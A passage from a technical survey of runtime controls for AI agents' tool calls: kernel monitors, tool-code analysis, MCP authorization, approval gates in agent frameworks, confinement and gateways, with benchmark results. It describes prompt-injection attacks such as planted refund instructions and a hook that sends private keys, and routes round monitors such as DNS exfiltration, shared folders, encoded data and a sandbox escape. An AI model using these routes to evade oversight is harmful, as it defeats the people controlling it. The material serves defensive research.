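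In one of the 85 attack goals, which resembles the customer email, malicious code tried to read a configuration file and send its contents to an unrelated server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of the four versions of the attack, reasonably, since reading such a file does no harm by itself. It denied the sending every time. AgentBouncer cut the share of successful attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%, or 36 of 340. The agent solved about as many tasks as before, partly because a denial stops one system call and leaves the rest of the tool running. AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail.

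Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Another five added malicious code to a file that runs whenever somebody opens a command line. The arbiter had the name of this file but not the content to be written to it. In two cases, an earlier approval had covered too broad a folder. Attacks that planted instructions in the task succeeded twice as often as the rest (14% against 7%), since the arbiter also reads the task.

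AgentBouncer added 47 seconds (79%) and USD 0.0036 (38%) to the average task. An average task produced 28,167 decisions, of which the arbiter made 7.8. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every decision to the arbiter would take 25.5 hours and cost about USD 13 per task. When they removed the arbiter and had AgentBouncer refuse everything outside the list of routine permissions, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks.

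Joos and Pradel cite the reference monitor as their model. AgentBouncer does well on Anderson's second requirement, that the checker always be invoked, because it mediates file access, network access, program starts and process control while a tool runs. It fails the requirement that people be able to analyse the checker completely, because nobody can do that for a language model. An operator might prefer fixed rules for a small set of critical files and leave the rest to the arbiter.

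A check at this level covers only the machine it runs on. If another company runs the email server, the system calls that open and send files happen on that company's computer. AgentBouncer can inspect the request that goes to the server but not what the server does with it.

### Analysing the tool's code in advance

Adam and colleagues start from the tool's code, an approach that could also work for a server on somebody else's machine. In their design, a program examines the code without running it, traces every route to an effect such as writing a file or sending data, and produces a synopsis, a short list of what the tool may do. For the file-writing tool with the hidden metrics, the synopsis includes writing to the network, which the tool's description omitted. A policy engine on the user's side compares the synopsis with the user's rules before each call and refuses the call if they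 conflict.

The analysis is pessimistic because it considers everything the code might do. A tool that writes to whatever path it receives could overwrite any file, so a rule that permits writing only in the project folder would block the tool. Under this design, the tool's developer therefore has to wrap each such operation in its own sandbox, which checks the actual path or web domain when the operation runs. The policy engine sends the sandbox's rules with every call, so one user's rules do not affect another's. Since the developer might forget a sandbox or tamper with its settings, a second analysis confirms that the code sends every effect through a sandbox and never alters the rules before they reach it.

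Adam and colleagues compared a prototype of this combined approach with three alternatives in three scenarios. Each scenario had a harmless version, which a correct defence allows, and a harmful version, which it blocks.

| Defence | Harmless versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules around the whole server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis without sandboxes | 2 | 3 |
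| Code analysis with sandboxes (the prototype) | 3 | 3 |

The third scenario has the same structure as the customer email. An agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on a code-sharing site. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key. The prototype can block network access for the publishing step, or it can hide the file from that step so that the rest of the project is still published. It could likewise hide customers.csv from the mail tool and let the agent send the summary.

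Six cases replayed from recorded sessions show that the idea works but give no failure rate. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a perfect source supplied the right rules for each call. This is a large assumption because recognising that a file is sensitive is much of the problem. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with Python and JavaScript, the languages developers use for many tool servers. For a remote server, the user also needs proof, for example from special hardware, that the server is running the code that the program analysed.

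The prototype controls web traffic only by domain name. Reading a mailbox and sending a message may use the same domain, in which case the sandbox must permit both or neither.

### At the service that owns the resource

The company's mail service is the last place to stop the email. A check here applies to every message that goes through the service, whether it comes from the agent, a forgotten script or a person. The service can read the recipient and the attachment, so it can block a file of customer addresses from being sent outside the company. It has no information about what the employee asked for or the agent's recent query to the customer database. It also covers only email, so an agent that can reach the web could upload the file instead. A check at the customer database controls access to the records but not what happens to them afterwards.

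The service's owner has to build the check, and the agent's developer doesn't have to do anything. But with many services, the rules end up scattered among many owners, which is the problem a policy layer was supposed to solve.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) standardises part of this check for MCP servers. A server that requires authorisation returns an error to any request without a valid token and tells the client where to get one. A token is a string of characters that proves somebody has granted access. To get one, the client usually opens a browser window where the user approves the access. The client then receives the token and includes it in every later request. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. If a scope is missing, the server should refuse the request and name the scopes required, and the client can then ask the user to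 grant them.

The server must confirm that each token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. Otherwise, the email server could pass the employee's token to the mail service, which would then treat the server as the employee. The email server needs a separate credential for the mail service. But if that credential is a single powerful account, the mail service can't identify the employee behind a request, and the email server becomes a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler unless it checks each caller itself.

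These rules are strict, but authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that support authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification. Servers that use stdio should not follow it, and instead take their credentials from the environment in which they start. An inventory of tool servers therefore needs to record which ones require a token.

A valid token also shows only that the user let this client use the email tool, not that the user wanted customers.csv sent to a partner. A server may consider a request's arguments when deciding which scopes it needs, so it could require an extra permission for recipients outside the company, but the specification doesn't require this. According to the Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap, authorisation assumes that a person approves access in a browser. Many agents now run in the cloud while the user is absent, or delegate narrower tasks to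 other agents, and a standard way for servers to recognise them is still being prepared.

### When another company runs the agent

A company that uses a hosted assistant such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot doesn't control the agent's code, the machine it runs on, or the network between the agent and the vendor's tools. Errico's fourth architecture therefore depends on the vendor providing a hook, a point in its system where it consults the customer's policy service before every tool call. The vendor must wait for the answer before carrying out the call, because otherwise the hook can only log an action, such as sending an email, and not block it. The vendor must also let the customer choose to have calls refused when the policy service doesn't respond.

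The customer writes the rules, but the vendor enforces them, so the customer has to trust that no tool call skips the hook. If the vendor sends the policy service only the tool's name and arguments, the service could block emails to outside recipients but could not connect the email to the earlier database query. If the vendor offers no hook, the customer can still put checks on the tools and services it exposes to the agent.

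### Combining positions

The table compares the positions for the customer email. Errico's ratings and the remarks on cost that give no figures are judgements. The figures come from the tests above and measure different things.

| Position | What the check can use | What it misses | Who must cooperate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | User's request, conversation, tool name and arguments | Calls that avoid the patched code, and the tool's own behaviour | Agent's developer | Upkeep with each framework, and a median delay of 8.3 ms per call in Aegis |
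| Gateway | Tool name, arguments and results | Actions outside the protocol, the model's reasoning and the tool's own behaviour | Whoever runs the network | An extra network step per call, and under 1 ms for the rules in Microsoft's toolkit |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections | Purpose, encrypted contents and anything on other machines | Whoever runs the machine, and the agent's developer for AgentBouncer | Very low for fixed rules, 47 s per task for AgentBouncer |
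| Tool's code (analysis with sandboxes) | Everything the code might do, and the actual path or domain | Differences between requests to the same domain | Tool's developer | Changes to every tool |
| Service that owns the resource | Account, recipient and contents | User's request, earlier steps and other exits | Service's owner | A separate check for each service |
| Vendor's hook | Whatever the vendor passes on | Calls that the vendor leaves out | Vendor | A round trip to the policy service |

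Errico recommends combining several positions. For agents that a company runs itself, instrumentation in the agent would make the decisions that need context, a gateway would apply the same rules to protocol traffic, and a kernel monitor would catch whatever bypasses both. The monitor's rule can be simple. If it blocks every outside connection except the one to the gateway, the mail script the agent wrote fails, even though the monitor does not recognize that the script was sending an email.

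In this arrangement, the layers can reach conflicting decisions or work from different information. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes making one decision with the full context and then enforcing it in the network, the identity system, the machine and the data store. For the email, the identity system could withhold permission to send, the network could block the partner's address, and the data store could remove the customers' names from the file. The action proceeds only if every applicable part enforces its share of the decision.

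Tallam has built only the decision-making core, which takes a few microseconds per decision, and has not tested the full system with a working agent. Each of the four layers in the design can also block legitimate work, so a fault in any one of them could keep the employee's summary from reaching the partner.

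## Approvals and cancellations that do not stop every action

A check in the right place can still come at the wrong time. Suppose the company now requires a manager's approval before the sales agent sends customer data to a partner. The agent requests approval and the manager rejects it two minutes later, but the file has already been sent. An action can also take effect twice after a single approval, or take effect after somebody has cancelled the run that started it. Mediation is then incomplete because of timing, as it was for the packet that missed the firewall during a rule update.

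Developers seldom write the approval step themselves. They build agents on a framework, a library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls, and many frameworks offer ways to pause for a person's approval, cancel a run or set a deadline. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these features stop actions in six widely used open-source frameworks.

### Four conditions for a stop

Khan turned an operator's expectations into four conditions:

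1. While a run waits for a person's decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. After the caller learns of a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, after which the tool can't take it back. An email reaches that point when the tool hands it over for delivery. Preparing the message and asking for permission come before that.

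No framework formally guarantees these conditions. They come from feature names and vendors' descriptions. LangChain's *Interrupts*, which documents the LangGraph framework, describes the feature as a way to "pause graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch. A maintainer could still object that an action that doesn't require approval is free to run while another waits. Khan leaves it to maintainers to say which behaviours are bugs, because the result for the operator is the same either way.

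### A pause that stops one branch

Khan's basic tests use no language model. Each is a small workflow in which a function writes a line to a log at its commit point, so the log shows whether the action came before or after the decision.

LangGraph runs a workflow in steps, and the branches within a step run at the same time. One branch could request a manager's approval to email a customer file while another uploads the same file to a partner's website.

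1. The framework starts both branches.
2. The email branch reaches the approval request and suspends itself.
3. The upload branch has received no instruction to wait, so it uploads the file.
4. The step ends, and the framework returns control to the program that shows the manager the request.
5. The manager rejects the email, which is never sent. The upload finished before the request appeared on the screen.

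A faster manager would not help, because the parallel action took effect during the pause in all 20 runs at each length Khan tested, from zero to two seconds. In another test, the action was a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

All five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action had this leak. They schedule work in four different ways, so one programmer's mistake can't explain the leak. The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no prior approval step that could leak.

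Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows with one approval gate each. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the gate in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path. A developer who lays out a LangGraph workflow in advance can therefore avoid the leak by putting every consequential action behind the gate. This is harder when a model decides at run time which calls to make together.

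The other conditions failed less uniformly.

| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
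| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |

The repeats in LangGraph are a documented design choice. When a paused run resumes, the interrupted part of the workflow restarts from its beginning, and LangChain warns that any code before the pause runs again. If that code sent an email, the recipient gets a second copy. Three other frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it.

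Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the tool runs. Python can interrupt a function that regularly hands back control, but a tool on a worker thread runs until it finishes. In the Python frameworks, the actions that occurred after cancellation came from such threads. In JavaScript, even ordinary asynchronous code finished after cancellation.

Other designs have the same limit. *Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for tool-using agents that passes cancellation signals only to tools that support them. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening personal AI assistants, makes a stop take effect at checkpoints between actions, because killing a thread halfway can leave shared data half changed. That is a good reason, but an action already under way when the operator presses stop may still complete.

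The OpenAI Agents SDK won't attach its timeout to a tool it can't cancel. That seems better than a timeout that reports success while the tool keeps working.

### How often models trigger the leak

In an agent, the leak can occur only if the model requests the action that needs approval in the same turn as at least one other call. Khan gave models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they did this. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it called the sensitive tool, Llama 3.3 in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash never.

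The averages hide large differences between tasks. On a clean-up task, the share was 75% for GPT-4o, 90% for Llama and zero for Claude, but Claude's share was 34% of runs on a transfer task. Llama's rate also varied with the connection to the model, from close to zero through a shared routing service to 8% through another provider.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened in every run in which a model produced the triggering plan, which was nearly inevitable because the test workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. The overall rate of 18% is a poor guide to ordinary use because the tasks were chosen to provoke the problem.

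Ordinary use looked safer on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, where GPT-4o and Claude usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Of 431 turns with tool calls, 71 included an action that would need approval, and none of those 71 also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o made two or more changes in a single turn in 9 of its 52 turns with such actions, while Claude never did.

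But a model that works one step at a time on one task may not do so on another. Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each call for two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. Tasks that call for more than one change are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least two changes.

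An attacker can also cause a model to produce such a plan. In another test, a support ticket contained a hidden instruction to issue a refund. Four models processed the ticket 100 times each and requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 121 of the 400 runs, 95 of them with GPT-4o. LangGraph issued the refund during the approval pause every time.

There is less evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 public reports of failed stops, most of them about repeated actions or parallel approval requests that the framework mishandled. None described a parallel action that ran while an approval was pending. Operators might not notice such an action, but these reports are not evidence that it happens.

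### One gate for every effect

Khan argues that a framework has three options if it runs branches at the same time and an approval suspends only its own branch. It can make all actions with outside effects wait until every approval in the step is settled, which sacrifices speed. It can let some actions take effect before those approvals are settled. Or it can send every action through an admission point that keeps its own record of decisions, separate from the step's schedule.

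Changing to a more reliable workflow engine isn't enough. Khan tested Temporal, which records completed work so that it can recover from crashes. It prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still took effect during an approval wait. (Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest otherwise.)

Khan's own solution, SoundGate, is an admission point in a separate process outside the framework. A developer wraps each tool in about 20 lines of code. The wrapper asks the gate before the tool acts and goes ahead only if the answer is "release". A request names the run, a key for the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then works through these rules in order:

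1. Refuse if somebody has cancelled the run.
2. Refuse if the gate has already released this action in this run.
3. Refuse if a person has already rejected it.
4. Hold the action if it needs approval, until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The rules give the gate one property for each of the four conditions. It holds an action until there is a decision, makes rejections permanent, blocks repeats, and releases nothing more from a cancelled run. In the example with the manager, the upload now waits for approval along with the email, and rejecting both leaves the file where it was. The upload waits only because somebody marked it as needing approval. Without that mark, rule 5 would release it immediately, even while the email is on hold.

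Each action must have its own key, which stays the same when the action is repeated. "Refund" plus the order number would work. If the wrapper generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect repeats. If two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second, which will probably lead to a complaint.

A hold stops one action and leaves the rest of the agent running. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for company software, in which the system saves the complete call, including its arguments, and executes exactly what the approver read. The agent does other work meanwhile, but it may base its plans on a situation that the pending decision will change. SoundGate leaves that problem to other tools. It also cannot reverse an action that it has released, or treat several stages as a single action. If a person approves the first stage of a payment and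 rejects the second, the first remains in force.

SoundGate fails closed when the wrapper can't reach the gate. To keep an action from waiting forever, an operator can add a small program that rejects it after a time limit.

Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with every effect going through SoundGate, and none leaked. SoundGate also blocked every failure the tests had found across all six frameworks. To check that it didn't obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail conversations with the gate and 20 without, approving each change immediately. The gate released all 20 changes the agent requested, though 20 are too few to rule out rare mistakes. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds and the maximum 3.3, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Saving each decision to disk before answering raises the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still negligible beside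 the time a person takes to decide.

### What has a proof and what has only tests

Khan gave computer-checked proofs that the four properties hold in a mathematical model of the gate's decision logic, for any number of runs and actions. A separate program searched every order of events for up to four runs with three keys, covering about 75 million states, and found no violation.

The proofs are about a model of the gate, but the gate that people install is a Rust program. Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on both, and their results never differed. They also gave the same results for every possible operation in a small version with two runs and two keys. Another tool ran the Rust code through all possible orderings of two competing threads in three small scenarios. These tests are strong evidence that the program matches the model, but they don't prove it. The proofs also don't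 cover Rust's standard library, the network, the disk or the optional version that runs on several machines.

During development, random tests showed that resubmitting a held action without the approval flag could get it released twice. The search through the model's states found a second error, in which a late rejection left the gate recording an action as both released and rejected.

All of this depends on complete mediation, because calls to an unwrapped tool bypass the gate. Khan describes finding every such tool in a real codebase as the real work of integration. In 117 of 1,000 runs, Llama requested tools that didn't exist. If a framework passes unknown names to a general-purpose function, that function is also a bypass path until it is wrapped. Khan therefore also tested ways for the operating system to block network traffic that avoids the gate.

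### Why holding an action allows more policies

SoundGate holds an action because a person needs time to decide. Holding is also useful when the evidence for a decision doesn't exist yet.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them, either before or after taking them. Suppose a program asks to take three apples before it has paid. If the monitor can only allow the action or stop the program, either choice may be wrong, because the program might never pay if allowed to continue, or might have been about to pay when stopped. A monitor that can hold actions delays the request until the program pays, then releases both actions together. If the program does something else instead of paying, the monitor issues a warning and stops it before any apples are taken.

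Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce any policy that a computer can check on a single finite run of a program. The monitor holds back every action until the sequence so far obeys the policy, then releases the held actions. A monitor that can only stop the program is mostly limited to "never do this" policies, in which nothing later can repair a violation.

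A monitor loses the advantage of holding actions when an action can't wait. If a program needs an action's result before it can continue, the delay changes what the program does. If the monitor must forward each legitimate action immediately and the program may act in any order, the ability to hold actions gives the monitor no extra power.

The monitor must also be able to intervene. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) analyses monitors that can control only some actions, and separates actions that a monitor can block, add, or both from those it can only observe. A monitor can't even observe an email sent over a path that bypasses it.

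Some systems reverse harmful actions afterwards instead of holding them, but not every action can be reversed. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking with a refundable flight, a hotel with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email. The agent can cancel the flight and pay the hotel's fee, but nobody can unsend the email. *Atomix* therefore lets tools run when the agent calls them and makes their effects permanent only when the whole transaction can safely settle. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) likewise stages a task's irreversible effects and checks the combined result before releasing any of them.

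### Kairos

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the agent. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same file operations and web requests, so individual tools don't need wrappers. This approach too assumes that the monitored channels are the only way out of the machine. The monitor also lets through all traffic to the company that provides the model.

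Kairos refuses any action that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It defers everything else to what Hempel and colleagues call an oracle, which is a separate language model by default but can also be a person. The oracle can't override a refusal.

While a decision is pending, file changes go into a copy that only the agent can use. A web request that changes something waits at a proxy, and the agent continues with a stand-in reply. The oracle has to decide on a request for information immediately, because the agent needs the answer.

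In the main example, a coding agent follows an online guide to set up a project. An attacker has added a step to the guide that installs a hook, a script that runs whenever somebody saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would break ordinary work, but allowing this one would leave the attacker's script in place. Kairos keeps the hook in the copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a version, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. The policy blocks the attempt, and the oracle discards the hook based on that evidence.

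Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three prompt injection benchmarks. In AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, Kairos | Tasks solved without attack, no defence | Tasks solved without attack, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
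| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version refused everything it would otherwise have deferred to the oracle. On AgentDojo, about as many attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 42.7% of its tasks. The rules about trusted sources therefore provide most of the security, and deferring to the oracle lets the agent solve more tasks. CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's program before it reads anything untrusted, cut the attack success rate further, to 0.2%, but the agent solved only 38.0% of its tasks.

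The policy released 83% of actions directly when there was no attack, so the oracle made few decisions. It wrongly refused one legitimate action in those runs. Its calls increased the number of tokens (pieces of text that the models process) by 17.7%. The monitor added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request.

Holding actions reduces task success more on long tasks. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the agent solved 37.1% with Kairos while under attack, compared with 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. Kairos can discard a held action, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the agent's memory, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened. The prototype keeps only one group of held actions open at a time, so another action that needs holding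 forces an early decision on the first group.

The oracle uses the attacker's text as evidence and can be misled by it. The attacks that still succeeded in AutoDojo involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. Kairos identifies trusted and sensitive values by matching text, so an agent that deliberately encodes a customer's address could get it past the check.

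The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected the decision procedure to them through an adapter instead of running the agents in the virtual machine. The success rates therefore measure how well Kairos decides, not whether anything can get around it. The adapter also gave the policy each tool's name and arguments. At the real boundary, the policy gets only paths, web addresses and contents, so the oracle would probably make more of the decisions.

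## Making the checkpoint the only route to a resource

SoundGate and Kairos protect a resource only if the agent has no other way to reach it. Whoever runs the agent has to ensure this by preventing the agent from reaching anything except the gateway and by making the resource refuse any request that didn't come through the gateway. Without these measures, the gateway works only as long as every program and every developer follows the convention of using it.

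### What each measure covers

In the graph of subjects and resources, confining the agent removes every arrow out of it except the one to the gateway, and locking the resource removes every arrow into it except the one from the gateway. Either measure makes the graph test pass for that agent and that resource. Confining the agent also forces it through the gateway to reach any other resource, while locking the resource forces every other subject through the gateway to reach it.

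Suppose the company confines an agent so that it can reach the staff database only through the gateway, but the database still accepts the old password. The reporting script can still bypass the gateway, and so can an employee who knows the password or a second agent that somebody starts on an ordinary laptop.

Now suppose the database accepts connections only from the gateway, but the agent has open internet access. Nobody can read a salary from the database unchecked. The agent can still send any website the salaries it was allowed to read. It can also reach every resource that the company hasn't locked yet, such as a file server with last month's copy of the staff table.

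Confinement therefore protects all resources from one agent, and locking protects one resource from everybody. A company that does both can also survive a single mistake. If somebody opens the firewall, the database still refuses the agent, and if the password leaks, the agent still has no route to the database. (This fails if one administrator account controls both the firewall and the database, because an intruder with that account can undo both.)

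The database has to recognise the gateway to refuse everybody else. Checking the network address alone is weak, because any other program on the gateway's machine has the same address. A password that only the gateway holds is stronger until somebody copies it, so the database should require both. The real credentials are best kept at the gateway, because an agent that never had the database password can't leak it or save it in a file for a later script.

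### A pay report, step by step

Suppose the human resources department has an agent prepare a monthly report on average pay in each department. The agent needs a credential to identify itself to the gateway. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, proposes a credential that expires when the task ends and works only for the agent it was issued to.

1. A scheduler starts the agent. The commands and scripts that the agent writes run in a new virtual machine that contains no passwords. The runtime runs outside that machine. The virtual machine can connect only to the runtime, and the runtime can connect only to the gateway and to the company that provides the model.
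2. The gateway issues a credential to the runtime. It names the agent, the manager on whose behalf it works and the task, and it expires after ten minutes. It is tied to a cryptographic key that only the runtime holds.
3. The model asks for average pay by department. The runtime signs the request with its key and sends it to the gateway with the credential.
4. The gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and whether this task permits this query. The task permits averages but not individual salaries.
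5. The gateway logs in to the database with the real password, from the only address that the database accepts. It runs the query, records it in the log and returns the averages.
6. When the task ends, the credential expires and the scheduler deletes the virtual machine.

In Silverlock's design, an agent can never obtain more access than its task allowed at the start, so any further access requires a new task. An administrator writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system grants only the permissions shared by the template, the person who started the task and the agent service, and then applies the resource owner's rules. For example, if the template includes bonuses but the manager who starts the task may not see them, the agent can't see them either.

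DPoP, a current standard for tying credentials to a key, signs the request type and web address but not the body, which would contain the database query. A program between the check and the database could therefore replace the query. Silverlock's solution is to freeze the complete request before the check and execute only that copy.

The table lists the bypass paths that this setup closes.

| Attempt | What stops it |
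|---|---|
| The agent writes a script that connects directly to the database | The virtual machine's network rules, and the database's refusal of the address |
| The agent finds the old database password in a file | The password change, since only the gateway has the new one |
| Somebody copies the task credential to another computer | The missing key, and the expiry time |
| The old reporting script logs in as usual | The database, which admits only the gateway |
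| The agent posts the averages on a website | The virtual machine's network rules |

If the virtual machine has access to a shared company folder, the agent can still send data out by leaving a file there that a nightly program emails to a partner. The agent's machine never opens a forbidden connection. Programs on the same computer can also exchange data through local sockets or shared memory, so the virtual machine should share nothing with its neighbours.

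Permitted services that act on behalf of other programs are harder to control. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the service that fetched software for the sandboxes was the escape route. A name server, which NIST exempts from mediation, can also be an escape route, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. The company that provides the model also receives everything the model reads, including the averages.

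Even if every request must pass through the checkpoint, a wrong rule can still leak a salary. For example, a rule that lets users query a department's average pay reveals an individual's salary when the department has only one employee.

### A kernel rule with one permitted destination

If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool bypasses SoundGate without warning. Khan provides a program that searches the code for unwrapped calls, but it can't follow calls constructed at runtime or search third-party libraries. Khan therefore also used the operating system to force traffic through the gate in two ways.

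One way is to put the tools and the gate in a private network inside the machine, with no connection to the outside. A tool that tries to contact an outside server gets the error "network is unreachable". The other way uses eBPF programs in the Linux kernel, which can apply to a chosen group of processes without any change to the network. Khan attached four, which cover opening a connection and sending a single message over both IPv4 and IPv6. Each program permits only the gate's address, and the kernel refuses all other destinations.

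Khan repeated the earlier repairs of five frameworks inside the private network. All the repairs still worked, and the kernel refused an unwrapped tool's connection each time. The main benefit is that if a developer mistakenly leaves a tool unwrapped, it now fails the first time anyone runs it, so somebody notices. Previously, it would have acted without permission.

These tests used scripted stand-ins for the model, which need no outside connection. A real agent usually has to reach its model provider, so either the rule must permit a second destination or the gate's machine must relay that traffic. A tool that can reach only the gate also can't deliver an email, so some program outside the confinement has to carry out the actions the gate releases. That program needs the same protection as the gate.

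Neither network rule covers files, local sockets or shared memory. Khan closed these channels with a system-call filter that blocks every call its profile doesn't list. A test tool got data out through all three channels without the filter and through none with it. The filter blocks all file writes, which would break many tools. Landlock, another Linux feature, can allow writes to a single folder. In Khan's test, the tool could write to its own folder but not to a shared one. All of this assumes that nobody exploits a kernel flaw and that the gate itself is sound.

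### The precedent in cloud networks

Operators of cloud software faced the same problem before AI agents became common. Istio, a widely used service mesh, puts a small proxy called a sidecar next to each program in a cluster of machines. The sidecars route the programs' traffic and apply the operator's rules. An operator can also set up an egress gateway, a dedicated exit for all traffic that leaves the cluster.

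According to Istio's *Egress Gateways*, Istio "cannot securely enforce that all egress traffic actually flows through the egress gateways". Only the sidecars direct traffic to the gateways, so an attacker who bypasses a sidecar can contact outside services directly. The operator has to prevent this by other means, such as a firewall that drops all outgoing traffic except the gateways', or a network that gives public addresses only to gateways.

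The documentation tests one such measure, a network policy in Kubernetes, the system that runs the cluster:

1. A program without a sidecar requests a page from CNN's website and receives it, although a gateway for that site exists.
2. The operator adds a policy that lets programs in this part of the cluster contact only the name servers and the parts that contain Istio and the gateway.
3. The program sends the same request, and the connection times out.
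4. The operator gives the program a sidecar and a rule that sends its traffic to the gateway. The request succeeds and appears in the gateway's log.

The documentation's first example also has a smaller gap, because the operator sends only unencrypted web traffic through the gateway. CNN's server redirects the unencrypted request to the encrypted address, and the program's next request goes straight to CNN. The page loads, and the gateway's log records the redirect but not the page. An operator who checked only that the page loaded and that the log had an entry would conclude that the gateway worked. The documentation points out the gap, but operators would have to notice it themselves in their own configurations.

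A network policy covers only one namespace, a named section of the cluster, according to Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters*. A program in a new namespace without a policy can still connect to the outside, so a firewall around the whole cluster is a safer default.

Istio's *Security Model* guarantees that all incoming TCP connections to a program in the mesh pass through its proxy, but makes no such guarantee for outgoing ones. By default, the proxy accepts both plain connections and mutually authenticated ones, in which each end proves its identity, so that older programs keep working while a company adopts the mesh. A program outside the mesh can therefore reach one inside it without proving its identity. Istio's *Security Best Practices* recommends switching to strict mode, which refuses plain connections.

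### A safety theorem that rests on isolation

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves what confinement can achieve against any agent, including a malicious one. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can act only through the tools the Airlock offers. The parties write down conditions that must always hold. In the main example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels that an agreed AI model has rated at least 7 out of 10.

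With every tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the conditions will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside services do. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock refuses the call without having to recognise the email as an attack.

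The theorem depends on an isolation assumption with three parts:

- Apart from its approved calls, nothing the agent does changes the outside world, the contract's records or a tool that is running. This covers files, network connections, shared memory and messages to other programs.
- A tool receives nothing from the agent except the input, which the Airlock fixes when the call starts.
- What happens during a call doesn't depend on what the agent is computing at the time.

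Under this assumption, anything that happens during a call with the agent present could also happen with all the agent's processes switched off. Developers can therefore analyse each tool once, without any agent, and apply the result to every agent.

The theorem then guarantees that the conditions hold from the start of the contract until it closes. In a standard contract, the agency gets paid only if the agent has proved that the goal was met, and the Airlock ends the contract early only for an agreed reason. If there is a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. The proof also assumes that the proof checker is sound, that the Airlock runs as designed and keeps the conditions between calls, that the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, that the records match reality, and that the written conditions express what the parties want.

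Ciliberto and colleagues also work out what goes wrong without isolation. Suppose the agent has its own access to the travel account and buys a flight that exceeds the budget. If the Airlock's ledger doesn't record the purchase, the ledger is wrong. If it does, the tool descriptions must allow for purchases like this, or the proofs based on those descriptions don't apply. But if the descriptions allow for such purchases, the agent could overspend during any call, so no call can be proved safe and the Airlock refuses them all.

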